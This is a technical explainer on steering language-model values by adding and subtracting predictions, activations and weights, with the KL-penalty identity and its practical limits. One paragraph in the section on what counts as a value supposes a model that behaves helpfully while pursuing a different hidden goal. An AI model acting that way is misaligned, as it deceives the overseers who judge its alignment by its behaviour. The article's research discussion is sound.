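# Specifying an AI model's values by adding and subtracting its predictions

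## Adding and subtracting behaviours: the basic idea

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers usually change a model's behaviour by writing instructions in its prompt or training it further on examples. A smaller family of methods adds and subtracts numerical objects that represent behaviours. To make a chatbot more honest and less flattering, for example, a developer finds one object that represents honesty and another that represents flattery, then adds a multiple of the first to the model's computation and subtracts a multiple of the second. Depending on the method, the objects are predictions, vectors inside the network or whole sets of weights. Researchers have used these methods to reduce toxic language, shift the sentiment of a text, make a model agree with its users more or less readily, and blend several styles in one reply.

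### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next one.

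Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities softmax produces, because the common factor cancels in the division. Logits are therefore log-probabilities up to an additive constant. Adding a number *d* to one logit multiplies that token's odds against every other token by exp(d), so adding to logits amounts to multiplying probabilities and then rescaling them to sum to 1.

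Suppose only three words can follow "The service was": "fine" with a logit of 2, "lovely" with 1 and "awful" with 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of 58%, 21% and 21%. Adding a politeness term of 0 for "fine", +1 for "lovely" and −1 for "awful" changes the probabilities to 47%, 47% and 6%. Doubling the term gives 27%, 72% and 1%, so "awful" becomes unlikely but still possible, without anyone writing a rule about that word.

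A language model turns text into logits through a stack of layers. At each token position, it passes a vector of numbers, called the activation, from layer to layer. Editing these vectors is usually called *activation engineering*. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes the part of the network that these edits target, the "residual stream". Each layer reads the current vector from the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. The network then decodes the final vector into the next-token prediction.

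A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training. Unlike activations, which differ with every input, the weights stay the same while the model runs. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a chosen set of examples, which changes the weights somewhat and gives the model new behaviours.

Developers can also train a model toward a reward, a score for how well a response serves some aim. They adjust the weights to raise the average reward minus a penalty for differing from a reference model, which is normally the same model before this round of training. The penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when the new distribution P equals the reference distribution Q and grows as P puts probability where Q puts little. The penalty also relates reward to log-probability, so some sums of predictions can be interpreted as sums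 of preferences.

### One formula, four places

Nearly all the methods fit one pattern:

edited = base + c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + cₙtₙ

The base is what the model would compute with no traits added or subtracted. Each term *t* stands for a trait, and its coefficient *c* sets how strongly the trait is added or, if *c* is negative, subtracted.

The most literal version adds output predictions. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, ran three models side by side: a base model, an "expert" that they had fine-tuned on text with a wanted attribute, and an "anti-expert" that they had fine-tuned on text with the unwanted one. With z for logits, their rule is

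softmax( z + α(z⁺ − z⁻) )

which is the same as multiplying the base model's probability for each token by (P⁺/P⁻) raised to the power α, and then rescaling so that the total is one. A token does well if the base model and the expert both give it a high probability and the anti-expert gives it a low one.

Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, generalised this to any weighted sum of log-probabilities. They derived the sum by finding the distribution that minimises a weighted total of KL divergences from all the ingredients, where a negative weight rewards distance from that ingredient. Their solution divides the sum by the total of the coefficients. In the rule of Liu and colleagues, the coefficients are 1, α and −α, which total 1, so the division has no effect. In a formula such as "child minus 0.6 adult", they total 0.4,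 so the division changes the effective weights to 2.5 and −1.5. The same coefficient can therefore have different effects in different papers.

"Child" and "adult" in that formula are the same model given two different prompts. Using prompts is the second way to do the arithmetic. The user runs the model once with each prompt and combines the two sets of predictions, so there is no need to train an expert.

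The third place is the activations. A steering vector is a direction that the user adds to the residual stream at some layer, usually the average difference between activations on examples with a trait and on examples without it. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) puts prompting in the same form, writing the activations under a steering prompt as the original activations plus a difference term. This is partly a matter of notation, since any two vectors differ by some third vector, but it makes the two methods easy to compare. The prompt's difference term changes from token to token and has no coefficient, whereas a steering vector is fixed and is multiplied by a coefficient.

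The fourth quantity that can be added or subtracted is a model's weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) defines a task vector τ as a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its starting weights. Editing a model with weights θ changes them to θ + λτ. With the starting model, λ = 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction.

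At the level of a single layer, the edits to weights and to activations are close relatives. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write both as

(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

where *h* is the incoming activation, *W* and *b* are the layer's weights and its constant offset, and the *m*'s are coefficients. A steering vector changes only the offset, so it gives the same push whatever the input. A change to *W* gives a push that depends on *h*.

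| Where | Term | Access needed | Cost at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output predictions | Logits of a tuned expert, minus those of an anti-expert | The base model's next-token logits or log-probabilities | One more model run per token for each added model |
| Prompts | The same model's predictions under another prompt | Next-token logits or log-probabilities; no training | One more run of the same model per token for each added prompt |
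| Activations | A steering vector at a chosen layer | The model's internal state while it runs | One vector addition per token |
| Weights | A task vector | The weights themselves | None |

The extra runs slow the model down. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, Dekoninck and colleagues measured 24.9 milliseconds per token for the plain model and 48.4 after they added one more prompted copy. They reduced the second figure to 30.4 with speculative sampling, in which the software drafts several tokens using the part of the formula that is faster to compute, then checks them all together against the full formula. The method needs only limited access to the model, however. Liu and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3 through a commercial interface that returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

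The formula also guarantees more when it adds logits than when it adds activations or weights. Softmax is applied directly to the summed logits, so the formula determines the next-token probabilities exactly. The effects of an edit to activations or weights still have to pass through the rest of a nonlinear network, so two edits together may not have the sum of their separate effects. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that task vectors add exactly in weight space, but the resulting behaviour can differ from what linearity would predict.

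### Why anyone would specify a value this way

People can often recognise a trait that they cannot define. *DExperts* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". A model tuned on toxic comments gives "her" a higher probability than "his" as the next word. No list of offensive words would include "her", and it would be hard to write a definition of toxicity precise enough to flag the word here but not elsewhere. The pair of tuned models still captures the distinction, and tuning them takes little text. With about 650 toxic comments and a matching amount of harmless text for the expert, Liu and colleagues cut toxicity to roughly the level of the best earlier method they tested.

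*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) shows the network the same multiple-choice question twice, once with the answer that exhibits a behaviour and once with the answer that exhibits its opposite. Subtracting the network's activations for the second version from those for the first cancels whatever the two versions share. Averaging over hundreds of pairs removes much of the remaining noise. Making a behaviour's vector this way takes under five minutes on one graphics processor.

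The other attraction is that the coefficient sets how strongly a behaviour applies, whereas a prompt like "be formal" doesn't specify how formal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, describe users who go back and forth with requests like "more concise" and "not that concise". They attach a slider to the phrase that alters the token probabilities directly. In a study with 12 participants, people came closer to the result they wanted than with prompting alone. In an example from Dekoninck and colleagues, a model with a "child" prompt was asked for a one-sentence fairy tale and wrote one suitable for children, about a brave princess and a grumpy dragon. When they subtracted 0.6 times the "adult" version, the tale read as though a child had made it up, with a unicorn that excretes ice cream and a land built of candy.

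Subtraction also addresses a weakness of instructions, since telling a model to avoid a subject can make it more likely to mention that subject. Dekoninck and colleagues give the example of asking a model not to mention cats.

Both advantages have drawbacks. A vector made from two sets of examples also captures any unintended differences between them, so a vector for honesty may also make answers longer. The coefficient gives less precise control than it appears to. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that stronger steering of activations tends to bring out more of a trait, but that beyond a certain range the model follows instructions less well and writes less fluently. It also reports that control over fine-grained traits is unreliable.

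### What counts as a value

In this literature, a value is a measurable tendency in a model's outputs. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) define AI values as behavioural traits that a model can express in the text it generates. The usual psychological surveys of human values ask people how far they agree with statements about enjoying life's pleasures or wanting to be spoiled. The researchers did not borrow such a scheme because these statements assume a respondent with coherent preferences about the world and are hard to apply to a chatbot's replies. Instead, they had a language model read responses and list the values each one expressed, which produced everyday words like "clarity" and "honesty". *Values in the Wild* (2025) applied the same approach to real conversations and found 3,307 distinct AI values, without claiming that they are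 intrinsic to the model.

The definition is workable, but the labels are less reliable than the numbers make them look. Arora and colleagues checked theirs by giving three human annotators 100 examples for each of 15 values. At least one annotator recognised the intended value in 99% of the examples for violence and 84% of those for honesty, but in only 38% of those for empathy. The researchers suggest that people overlook empathy because they expect it from every chatbot. The values also change together. Fine-tuning toward any of the 15 made the models' language more human-like, even when that wasn't the aim.

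A model's measured tendencies may differ from its goals, if it has any. For example, a model could act helpfully because doing so serves some quite different goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems grow more capable. Raising a model's honesty score changes what it writes, but showing that anything deeper has changed requires separate evidence.

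### Where the idea comes from

The best-known ancestor is arithmetic on words. Early neural networks for language assigned each word a vector, and researchers noticed that King minus Man plus Woman lands nearest to Queen. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, built a test of nearly 20,000 such analogies. The method was less reliable than its fame suggests. Among the four models they compared on equal terms, the best at questions about meaning got 55% right, counting only exact matches. The search also excluded the words in the question, so it could never return "king" as the answer to the example above. Ilharco and colleagues later applied the same arithmetic to model weights, where outdoor lions plus indoor dogs minus outdoor dogs gives indoor lions.

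Another source of the arithmetic on predictions is Hinton (2002). *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* proposed combining several probabilistic models by multiplying their probabilities and rescaling. The common alternative, a mixture, averages the probabilities, so it can never be sharper than its sharpest member. In a product, each expert can enforce a single constraint. Hinton's example is a sentence model in which one expert covers tense agreement, another covers number agreement between subject and verb, and a third covers the usual order of size and colour adjectives. A sentence scores well only if it satisfies all three constraints. Hinton noted that samples from a product are hard to draw. Language models largely avoid this problem because they choose one token at a time, so rescaling takes only a sum over the vocabulary. Liu and colleagues, who built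 on Hinton's idea, multiply by the expert's probability and also divide by the anti-expert's.

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner and his collaborators explicitly proposed editing a system's values, which neither of these lines of work had set out to do. They had steered a small network through mazes by subtracting an activation vector, and in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* they put forward the *algebraic value-editing conjecture*. It holds that many of the model properties that matter for alignment can be deeply changed without retraining, by methods as simple as running the model on prompts that invite nice completions and on prompts that invite the opposite, taking the difference in activations as a "niceness vector", and adding that vector whenever the model runs.

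Turner was ambivalent about strong versions of the claim, but he estimated the probability of a modest one, that the technique could quickly remove or modify values in a language model. He started at 60%, dropped to 35% on March 4, 2023, after several other vectors had failed in the maze network, and rose to 65% five days later based on further results and related work. He treated whether the technique would work well, deeply or reliably as a separate question.

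In a follow-up, Turner compared the idea to recording a person's brain activity with and without the smell of a donut, then adding the difference back later at the office to make the person want donuts there. By "want" he meant only that the edit steers behaviour toward the thing in some contexts. He also counted the configurations that would be possible if many such vectors could work together without interfering with one another. With five settings for each, from strongly subtracted to strongly added, *n* vectors would allow 5ⁿ configurations, or nearly ten million for ten traits.

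## When adding predictions adds up preferences

Softmax turns any sum of logits into valid probabilities, but those probabilities don't necessarily match what a weighted sum of preferences would call for. They match exactly under one common kind of training, in which developers tune a separate model for each value with the KL penalty introduced above. Adding up the models' changes in log-probability, weighted by value, then gives the same model as training on the rewards summed with the same weights. The proof is short, but ordinary use of these methods breaks at least one of its conditions.

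### From rewards to log-ratios

Let P₀(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to a complete response y, and R(y) the reward for that response. Training looks for the distribution P that maximises

average of R under P − β · KL(P‖P₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns this into

β log Z − β · KL(P‖P\*), with P\*(y) = P₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

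where Z is the total of P₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) over all responses. Only the second term depends on P, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only at P\*, which is therefore the unique optimum. Ideal training multiplies each response's probability by exp(R/β) and rescales. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as an update on evidence, with the reference model as the prior and exp(R/β) as the evidence.

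Taking logarithms gives the central identity:

log( P\*(y) / P₀(y) ) = R(y)/β − log Z

The left side measures how much more likely the response has become. The right side is the reward divided by β, plus a constant that is the same for every response. Anyone with both models can therefore work out how much higher one response scored than another without seeing the reward function.

Now take several models, tuned from the same reference with the same β for rewards R₁ to Rₙ. Multiply each log-ratio by a coefficient and add them. The total is (c₁R₁ + … + cₙRₙ)/β plus a constant, so the distribution

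P₀ × (P₁/P₀)^c₁ × … × (Pₙ/P₀)^cₙ

is, after rescaling, the optimum for the combined reward c₁R₁ + … + cₙRₙ. If the coefficients total 1, the reference model cancels and leaves a weighted geometric mean of the tuned models. A negative coefficient subtracts a reward. The expert and anti-expert rule of Liu and colleagues has this form too: if both models start from the base model, it adds α times the difference between their two rewards.

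Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove the general result in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. They wanted to generate text for any weighting of several rewards without retraining and without access to the rewards themselves. Their proof covers a family of penalties based on the ratio P/P₀. For the KL penalty, which developers mostly use, the method reduces to adding log-probabilities. Other penalties require other operations. For example, if the two distributions in the KL divergence are swapped, the combination uses a weighted sum of 1/Pᵢ instead of log Pᵢ.

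The identity also shows what the coefficient of a single value means. Shi and colleagues note that raising the ratio P\*/P₀ to the power β/β′ yields the optimum for a penalty of β′. A coefficient of 2 therefore has the same effect as training with half the penalty.

### Three responses and two values

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. A is kind but dishonest, B is honest but unkind, and C is honest and kind. With β set to 1, we find the model tuned for honesty by first multiplying the reference probabilities of B and C by *e*, about 2.718. This leaves A at 0.5 and gives 0.815 for B and 0.544 for C. We then divide each number by their total, 1.859.

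| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Honesty reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Kindness reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model tuned for honesty | 0.269 | 0.439 | 0.292 |
| Model tuned for kindness | 0.617 | 0.136 | 0.247 |
| Geometric mean of the two, rescaled | 0.443 | 0.266 | 0.292 |
| Optimum for the average reward | 0.443 | 0.266 | 0.292 |
| Plain average of the two | 0.443 | 0.287 | 0.270 |

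The geometric mean and the optimum agree exactly, as the identity requires. The plain average gives less probability to C, the response that serves both values, and more to B. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference by what each operation optimises. Multiplying favours consensus because it minimises the weighted total of KL(Q‖Pᵢ), as in the derivation by Dekoninck and colleagues, and this total is large when Q gives much probability to a response that some model considers unlikely. Averaging favours coverage because it minimises the total with the arguments swapped, KL(Pᵢ‖Q), which is large when Q gives little probability to a response that some model considers likely.

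Applying both values at full strength, with coefficients of 1 and 1, gives 0.372, 0.223 and 0.405, so C comes first. The formula then contains P₁ × P₂ / P₀. The division is easy to forget, but without it the result is 0.557, 0.201 and 0.242, because the reference model's tendencies are counted twice.

With the average reward, A is still the most likely response at 0.443, although its reward is half that of C. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025), a paper on choosing tokens at run time, points out that in general even the optimal model inherits the reference model's biases and can favour a response with a lower reward. It proposes choosing tokens by the ratio of their probability under the tuned model to their probability under the reference model, considering only tokens that are sufficiently likely under the tuned model. This follows the reward more closely but gives up some of what the penalty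 was meant to protect.

### A penalty that preserves the runners-up

Developers introduced the KL penalty to keep a single model from degenerating. Without it, as Korbak and colleagues show, the optimal model puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or on the few that tie for it. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The collapse is also a problem for combining models, because it destroys the information about every other response.

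Shi and colleagues give an example with four responses scored on honesty and kindness. The first scores 1 for honesty and −1 for kindness, and the second scores the reverse. Of the third and fourth, one scores ½ on both values and the other scores 0 on both. A model tuned for honesty with no penalty always gives the first response, and one tuned the same way for kindness always gives the second. At equal weights, the best compromise is the response that scores ½ on both, since the other three each average zero. But the tuned models would be identical whether that was the third response or the fourth, so no method that works from these models alone can reliably find it.

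A KL penalty keeps the missing information. If the fourth response is the good compromise, β = 1, and the reference model gives all four responses equal probability, the honesty model gives them probabilities of 0.474, 0.064, 0.174 and 0.287. The kindness model gives the same probabilities with the first two swapped. The geometric mean of the two models' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, is 0.215 for each of the first three responses and 0.355 for the fourth.

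The penalty's key property is that its slope becomes infinite as a response's probability approaches zero, so the optimum never rules a response out completely. Shi and colleagues call such a penalty a barrier and prove that, without one, every method of combining the models falls arbitrarily far short of the best result for some rewards. Total variation and chi-squared, two other common measures of distance between distributions, are not barriers.

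A very weak KL penalty satisfies the theorem but may not help much in practice. At β = 0.05, the honesty model in this example would produce the compromise response about once for every 22,000 times it produced its preferred response. Training on the model's own samples would almost never include the compromise, so the log-ratio for it would be largely guesswork.

### Models near their optimum

Real training stops before the optimum, so each log-ratio has some error. Shi and colleagues show that the combined model falls short of the best achievable objective by at most 2 · exp(C) · L. Here L is the largest gap, over all responses and all the models, between a response's log-probability under a tuned model and under the true optimum for that model's reward. C is an upper limit on the KL divergence from the reference model to any of these distributions.

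This is reassuring when L is small, but L covers whole responses. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so an error of 0.01 per token, always in the same direction, becomes 3 over 300 tokens. The bound is then at least 6, more than the entire range of a reward scored from 0 to 1. The bound also assumes positive coefficients that total 1. Subtraction needs more accurate models than averaging does, because with coefficients of 3 and −2, the errors in the two log-ratios can add up to 5L before rescaling, while a weighted average would keep them within L.

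Another error, which L doesn't measure, is using a model whose implied reward differs from the intended value. Any model that gives every response a positive probability is the exact optimum for some reward, namely β times its own log-ratio to the reference. Shi and colleagues use this to extend their method to models fine-tuned on example text, by assuming that such fine-tuning implicitly maximises a reward. Mathematically, such a reward always exists for these models, but it isn't guaranteed to be the intended value, because it also includes any accidental features of the examples, just as a steering vector does.

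Explicit rewards have a milder version of the same problem, since they usually come from a model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Korbak and colleagues cite two large projects in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. The identity adds up whatever the reward model learned from those choices.

### Whole responses and single tokens

The identity describes a distribution over complete responses y, but nearly all the methods in this family combine next-token predictions and rescale at each step, which generally produces a different distribution.

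*Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) gives a case small enough to check by hand. Two models write two-token responses, and a developer combines the models with equal weights. Both models start with "0" with probability 3/8 and "1" with probability 5/8. After "0", both give probability 0.5 to each of two options for the second token. After "1", one model gives 0.9 to the first option and 0.1 to the second, and the other does the opposite.

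Each of the two whole responses that start with "0" has a geometric mean probability of 3/8 × 1/2 = 0.1875. Each of the two that start with "1" has 5/8 × √(0.9 × 0.1), which is also 0.1875. The four responses should therefore be equally likely, and half of all responses should start with "1". Combining token by token instead gives "1" a probability of 5/8, because the models agree about the first token and the calculation doesn't yet include their disagreement about the second. To get the first token right, a developer would have to multiply its combined probability by a sum over everything that could follow, and for real responses that sum has far too many terms to compute.

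The token-by-token method therefore produces too many responses that begin with a point of agreement and lead into conflict. Chan and colleagues found this in actual text using GPT-2, a small early language model. They gave it the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the two sets of predictions to find people who were both physicists and authors. The token-level product put too much weight on endings such as "a great guy", which start with words that suit either prompt, and too little on "Carl Sagan". The researchers then scored 200 completions under a prompt that asked outright for a physicist and author. Those scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-response products and 0.090 with the token-level products.

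Even with only one value, applying a coefficient of 2 at every token is not quite the same as applying it to the whole response. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about temperature, the setting that raises every probability to a power. Raising the probabilities of whole texts to a power tends to keep the text coherent, but there is no practical way to do it exactly. The derivation by Dekoninck and colleagues doesn't remove the difference between the token and response levels, because it treats each token separately.

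The error depends on how much the models disagree. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that when the tuned models lie close to a common model, halving their distance from it cuts the KL divergence between the two results by a factor of about 16. To measure the gap on real models, they tuned copies of Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, for accuracy and for brevity on grade-school math problems. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on accuracy, the token-level distribution diverged from the intended one by at least 0.74, 1.64 and 1.33 nats on average (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). For models tuned toward helpfulness and harmlessness, the corresponding lower bounds were 0.06, 0.28 and 0.16 nats.

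They also tested a correction that generates several complete responses, records how much the models' predictions disagreed along each one, and moves from one response to the next with a probability that favours less disagreement. With three candidates per question, accuracy on the mathematics problems rose by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points and the answers became 11 to 26 tokens shorter. Generating the candidates together added 16% to 20% to the waiting time. For helpfulness and harmlessness, a correction with 17 candidates raised harmlessness but lowered helpfulness, and the weighted score fell at two of the three weightings. This is compatible with the theory, because the target balances reward against closeness to the reference model, so getting nearer to the target needn't raise the reward. The correction also doesn't scale easily. In a family of long responses built by repeating the two-token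 example, the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with length.

Whether the gap matters for a given task has to be tested. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) multiplies together the answer predictions that one model makes after several of its own chains of reasoning, and compares the token-level shortcut with a whole-answer correction that takes more compute. The correction mostly changed the surface form of the answers, so the paper keeps the shortcut. But one model's predictions will often agree across several lines of reasoning about the same question. Two conflicting values are a harder case, more like the physicist and the author.

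Image generators have a version of the same problem. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided at each step by the *score*, the gradient of the log-probability of images at that level of noise. Adding two models' scores is equivalent to adding their log-probabilities only at the last step, when no noise is left. Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023) show in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* that the equivalence fails at earlier steps, because multiplying two distributions and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise to each and then multiplying. They blame the sampling procedure for the resulting bad images, and get better ones by making repeated random adjustments at each noise level before moving to the next. Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, instead change the objective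 from the reward for the finished image to an estimate of how much each step improves on what the original model would have done. The combination is then exact at every step, but only for the new objective.

### Rewards on a common scale

The coefficients reflect how much each value matters only if a one-point difference means something comparable on every reward, and nothing in training ensures that it does. If the kindness reward for the three earlier responses ran from 0 to 10 while the honesty reward still ran from 0 to 1, equal coefficients would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.600, 0.004 and 0.396. B, the honest but unkind response, had a probability of 0.266 before the change of scale, with the same coefficients. Unequal penalties cause a similar distortion because a log-ratio contains R/β, so a reward counts double if its model was tuned with half the β.

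Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Swiss-Knife* for methods that score a batch of candidate continuations and choose among them. A value's influence on the ranking is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its scores, so the value whose scores vary most can dominate even if its assigned weight is low. They therefore subtract the batch average from each value's scores and divide by the standard deviation, which makes each value's influence equal to its weight. But if all the candidates are about equally honest, the division magnifies trivial differences between them and gives honesty its full influence on the ranking even though it barely distinguishes them.

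Another option is to rescale each reward by its minimum and maximum. This requires knowing the range in advance, so *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) instead scores each response against the others in its batch. The two approaches gave similar results in its experiments. Both are conventions that can't establish whether the step from the least to the most honest response is worth as much as the step from the least to the most kind, so someone has to decide.

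### The Bayesian reading

Many of these methods never involve a reward. A developer has a general model P(y) and versions that produce text with some trait, P(y|a) and P(y|b), and wants text with both. Bayes' rule gives P(y|a) = P(y) · P(a|y) / P(a), so the ratio P(y|a)/P(y) is proportional to P(a|y), the probability that a given text has the trait. Multiplying the ratios for a and b onto P(y) therefore gives

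P(y) · P(a|y) · P(b|y)

The correct expression has P(a and b|y) in place of the last two factors. This equals their product only if a and b are independent given the text, meaning that for a fixed text, knowing it has one trait doesn't change the probability that it has the other.

The condition is weaker than it sounds, because kindness and honesty may be correlated across texts without violating it. It always holds if the text completely determines whether each trait is present, but it can fail when the labels come from judgements. Suppose half the raters are generous and call a certain text both kind and honest, while the other half call it neither. Each label then has probability 0.5, so multiplying the two factors gives 0.25, but the probability of receiving both labels is 0.5. Redundant traits also cause problems. Adding "polite" and "courteous" as separate values applies nearly the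 same factor twice, which has a larger effect than a developer who thought of them as two small additions would expect.

The reward reading and the Bayesian reading agree when R/β is the logarithm of P(a|y), but the Bayesian reading has trouble with coefficients other than 1. A coefficient of 3 makes sense as three times the reward, but P(a|y)³ isn't the probability of anything obvious, except perhaps that three independent judges all see the trait. Dekoninck and colleagues make this criticism of earlier methods, especially for negative coefficients. The probability that a text lacks the trait is 1 − P(a|y), whereas subtracting the trait multiplies the text's weight by 1/P(a|y). If one text has a 1% probability of being toxic and another has 0.1%, their probabilities of not being toxic are nearly the same, at 0.99 and 0.999, but subtraction boosts the second text ten times as much, so it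 keeps rewarding distance from a trait even when the trait is effectively absent.

Conditional independence is not enough when no training example combines the two traits. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) examines this with simple computer-generated scenes. One model draws images with a single object in the lower left, and another draws a single object in the upper right. The image determines where its objects are, so independence given the image holds. The formula still can't produce a picture with both objects, because every such picture has probability zero under each model, and so the product is zero too. The developer imagined a broader distribution that includes two-object scenes, but neither model learned one. Softmax never gives a language model an exact zero, but the probabilities of combinations it has hardly seen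 may be small and unreliable.

Bradley and colleagues propose a different standard of success, called projective composition. The developer names the aspect of each model that matters, such as the style of one and the content of another, and the combination succeeds if it matches each model in that aspect. They prove that adding log-ratios achieves this if each trait changes its own separate set of features, independently of the rest, and leaves every other feature distributed as in a common background. The features can be pixels or come from any reversible re-description of the images, even an unknown one, although drawing samples from the result can then be hard.

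The choice of background, the distribution that each ratio divides by, strongly affected their results. They tried combining up to nine models, each of which drew one object at its own location. With an empty scene as the background, the method placed several objects correctly, but the images deteriorated as more were added. With the usual background, a model of all the training images, the method failed completely and often drew no objects. They also combined "photo of a dog" with "photo, with red hat" and got a dog in a red hat. Combining "photo of a dog" with "photo of a horse" gave odd results because both prompts determine the subject of the picture.

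By analogy, a value concerned with tone should combine well with one concerned with factual content, and "thorough" should combine badly with "brief". The analogy also suggests dividing by the predictions of a neutral version of the model that differs from the trait version only in lacking the trait. This is a guess about language models based on evidence about images, but it agrees with what the identity implies about using a common reference.

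### Values that no weighted sum expresses

Even if every condition held, a developer would still need reasons to think a weighted sum is the right way to combine the values. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if each member of a society ranks gambles by expected utility, if the society also does, and if the society is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. If values take the place of members, this is a serious argument for adding rewards. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, because each utility has an arbitrary scale, the same problem that arises with reward scales. It also applies only to the rewards, since the KL penalty is not an expected utility.

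Gérard Debreu's 1960 theorem covers choices without gambles. When at least three attributes matter and preferences are continuous, a sum can represent them exactly if the trade-offs within any group of attributes never depend on the levels of the others. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa call this mutual preferential independence in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), and say an analyst should check for it before writing down a sum. An additive utility over gambles, the case that suits models that produce responses at random, needs the stronger condition that preferences depend only on the separate chances of each good, not on how the goods occur together.

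Correctness and confidence fail that test. Suppose one model is confident when right and hesitant when wrong, and another does the reverse. If both are right half the time, both are also confident half the time, so any sum of a correctness reward and a confidence reward gives them the same average score. Almost everyone would prefer the first model, because the value of confidence depends on correctness, and a sum of separate rewards can't represent that dependence.

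Adding weighted scores can also rule out balanced responses. Suppose three responses score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for honesty and kindness. Under weights that total 1, one of the extreme responses always scores at least 5 and the balanced one always scores 4, so no choice of weights ranks it first. Karmakar and colleagues state the general rule that every candidate on the convex hull of the best available trade-offs, roughly the outer edge of their plotted scores, can be selected by some set of weights. No set of weights selects a balanced response that falls inside that edge.

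Absolute prohibitions need a different operation, because exp(R/β) is never zero and a finite penalty can only make a response rare. If the reference model gives forbidden content 1% of the time and the penalty lowers R/β by 10, forbidden content still appears about 460 times in a billion responses. Rewards from another value may also offset the penalty. Korbak and colleagues instead multiply the reference model by a filter that is 0 for forbidden texts and 1 for all others, which is equivalent to giving forbidden texts a reward of minus infinity. The relative probabilities of the permitted texts stay the same. Applying the filter to whole texts is equivalent to generating responses and rejecting the forbidden ones (*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, 2025).

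Strict priorities, such as the view that no amount of charm makes up for any loss of honesty, fall between the two cases. Debreu showed in 1954 that when honesty and charm both vary continuously, no numerical utility function, additive or otherwise, represents such a ranking.

A large weight can give one value priority over another when scores are coarse. If honesty comes in whole points and charm never scores above 10, a weight of 11 on honesty ensures that one point of it outranks any amount of charm. But if honesty is measured in hundredths of a point, the weight has to exceed 1,000, and it multiplies every error in the honesty model's log-ratio by the same factor. Large weights also move the combined model far from the reference, where nobody trained or tested it. Developers can account for interdependence between values by adding terms too, for example by tuning a model for "confident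 and correct" as a value in its own right, but ten values form 45 such pairs.

A developer can also replace the sum with a non-linear operator, such as the union operator of Dekoninck and colleagues. Another is the minimum, which Chan and colleagues include. It gives each response the lowest probability that any of the models assigns it and then rescales, so a response scores well only if every model gives it a fairly high probability. The minimum did best overall when they combined two prompts for one model on tasks such as arithmetic and database queries. But taking the minimum of the models does not generally give the optimum for the lower of their rewards, because each log-ratio contains its own unknown constant, log Z. In a weighted sum, these constants combine into a single constant that rescaling removes. In a minimum, they affect which model's value is lowest. For the three responses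 above, the minimum of the two tuned models gives 0.413, 0.209 and 0.379. The optimum for the lower of the two rewards is 0.372, 0.223 and 0.405, and computing it requires the rewards themselves or the missing constants.

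## Combining expert and anti-expert models

Liu and colleagues published the expert and anti-expert rule in 2021, three years before Shi and colleagues proved when sums of this kind are optimal. GPT-2 sometimes produced abusive text after a harmless prompt, and Liu's team wanted to prevent this without retraining the model. Other researchers have since reused the formula, often unchanged, to make large models follow instructions, reason at length and set aside facts they learned in training.

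### The original procedure

The base model was GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights. Steering it takes four steps:

1. Collect wanted and unwanted text. Liu and colleagues used online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters marked it so, and as non-toxic if none did. This gave them about 160,000 toxic comments and 1.4 million non-toxic ones.
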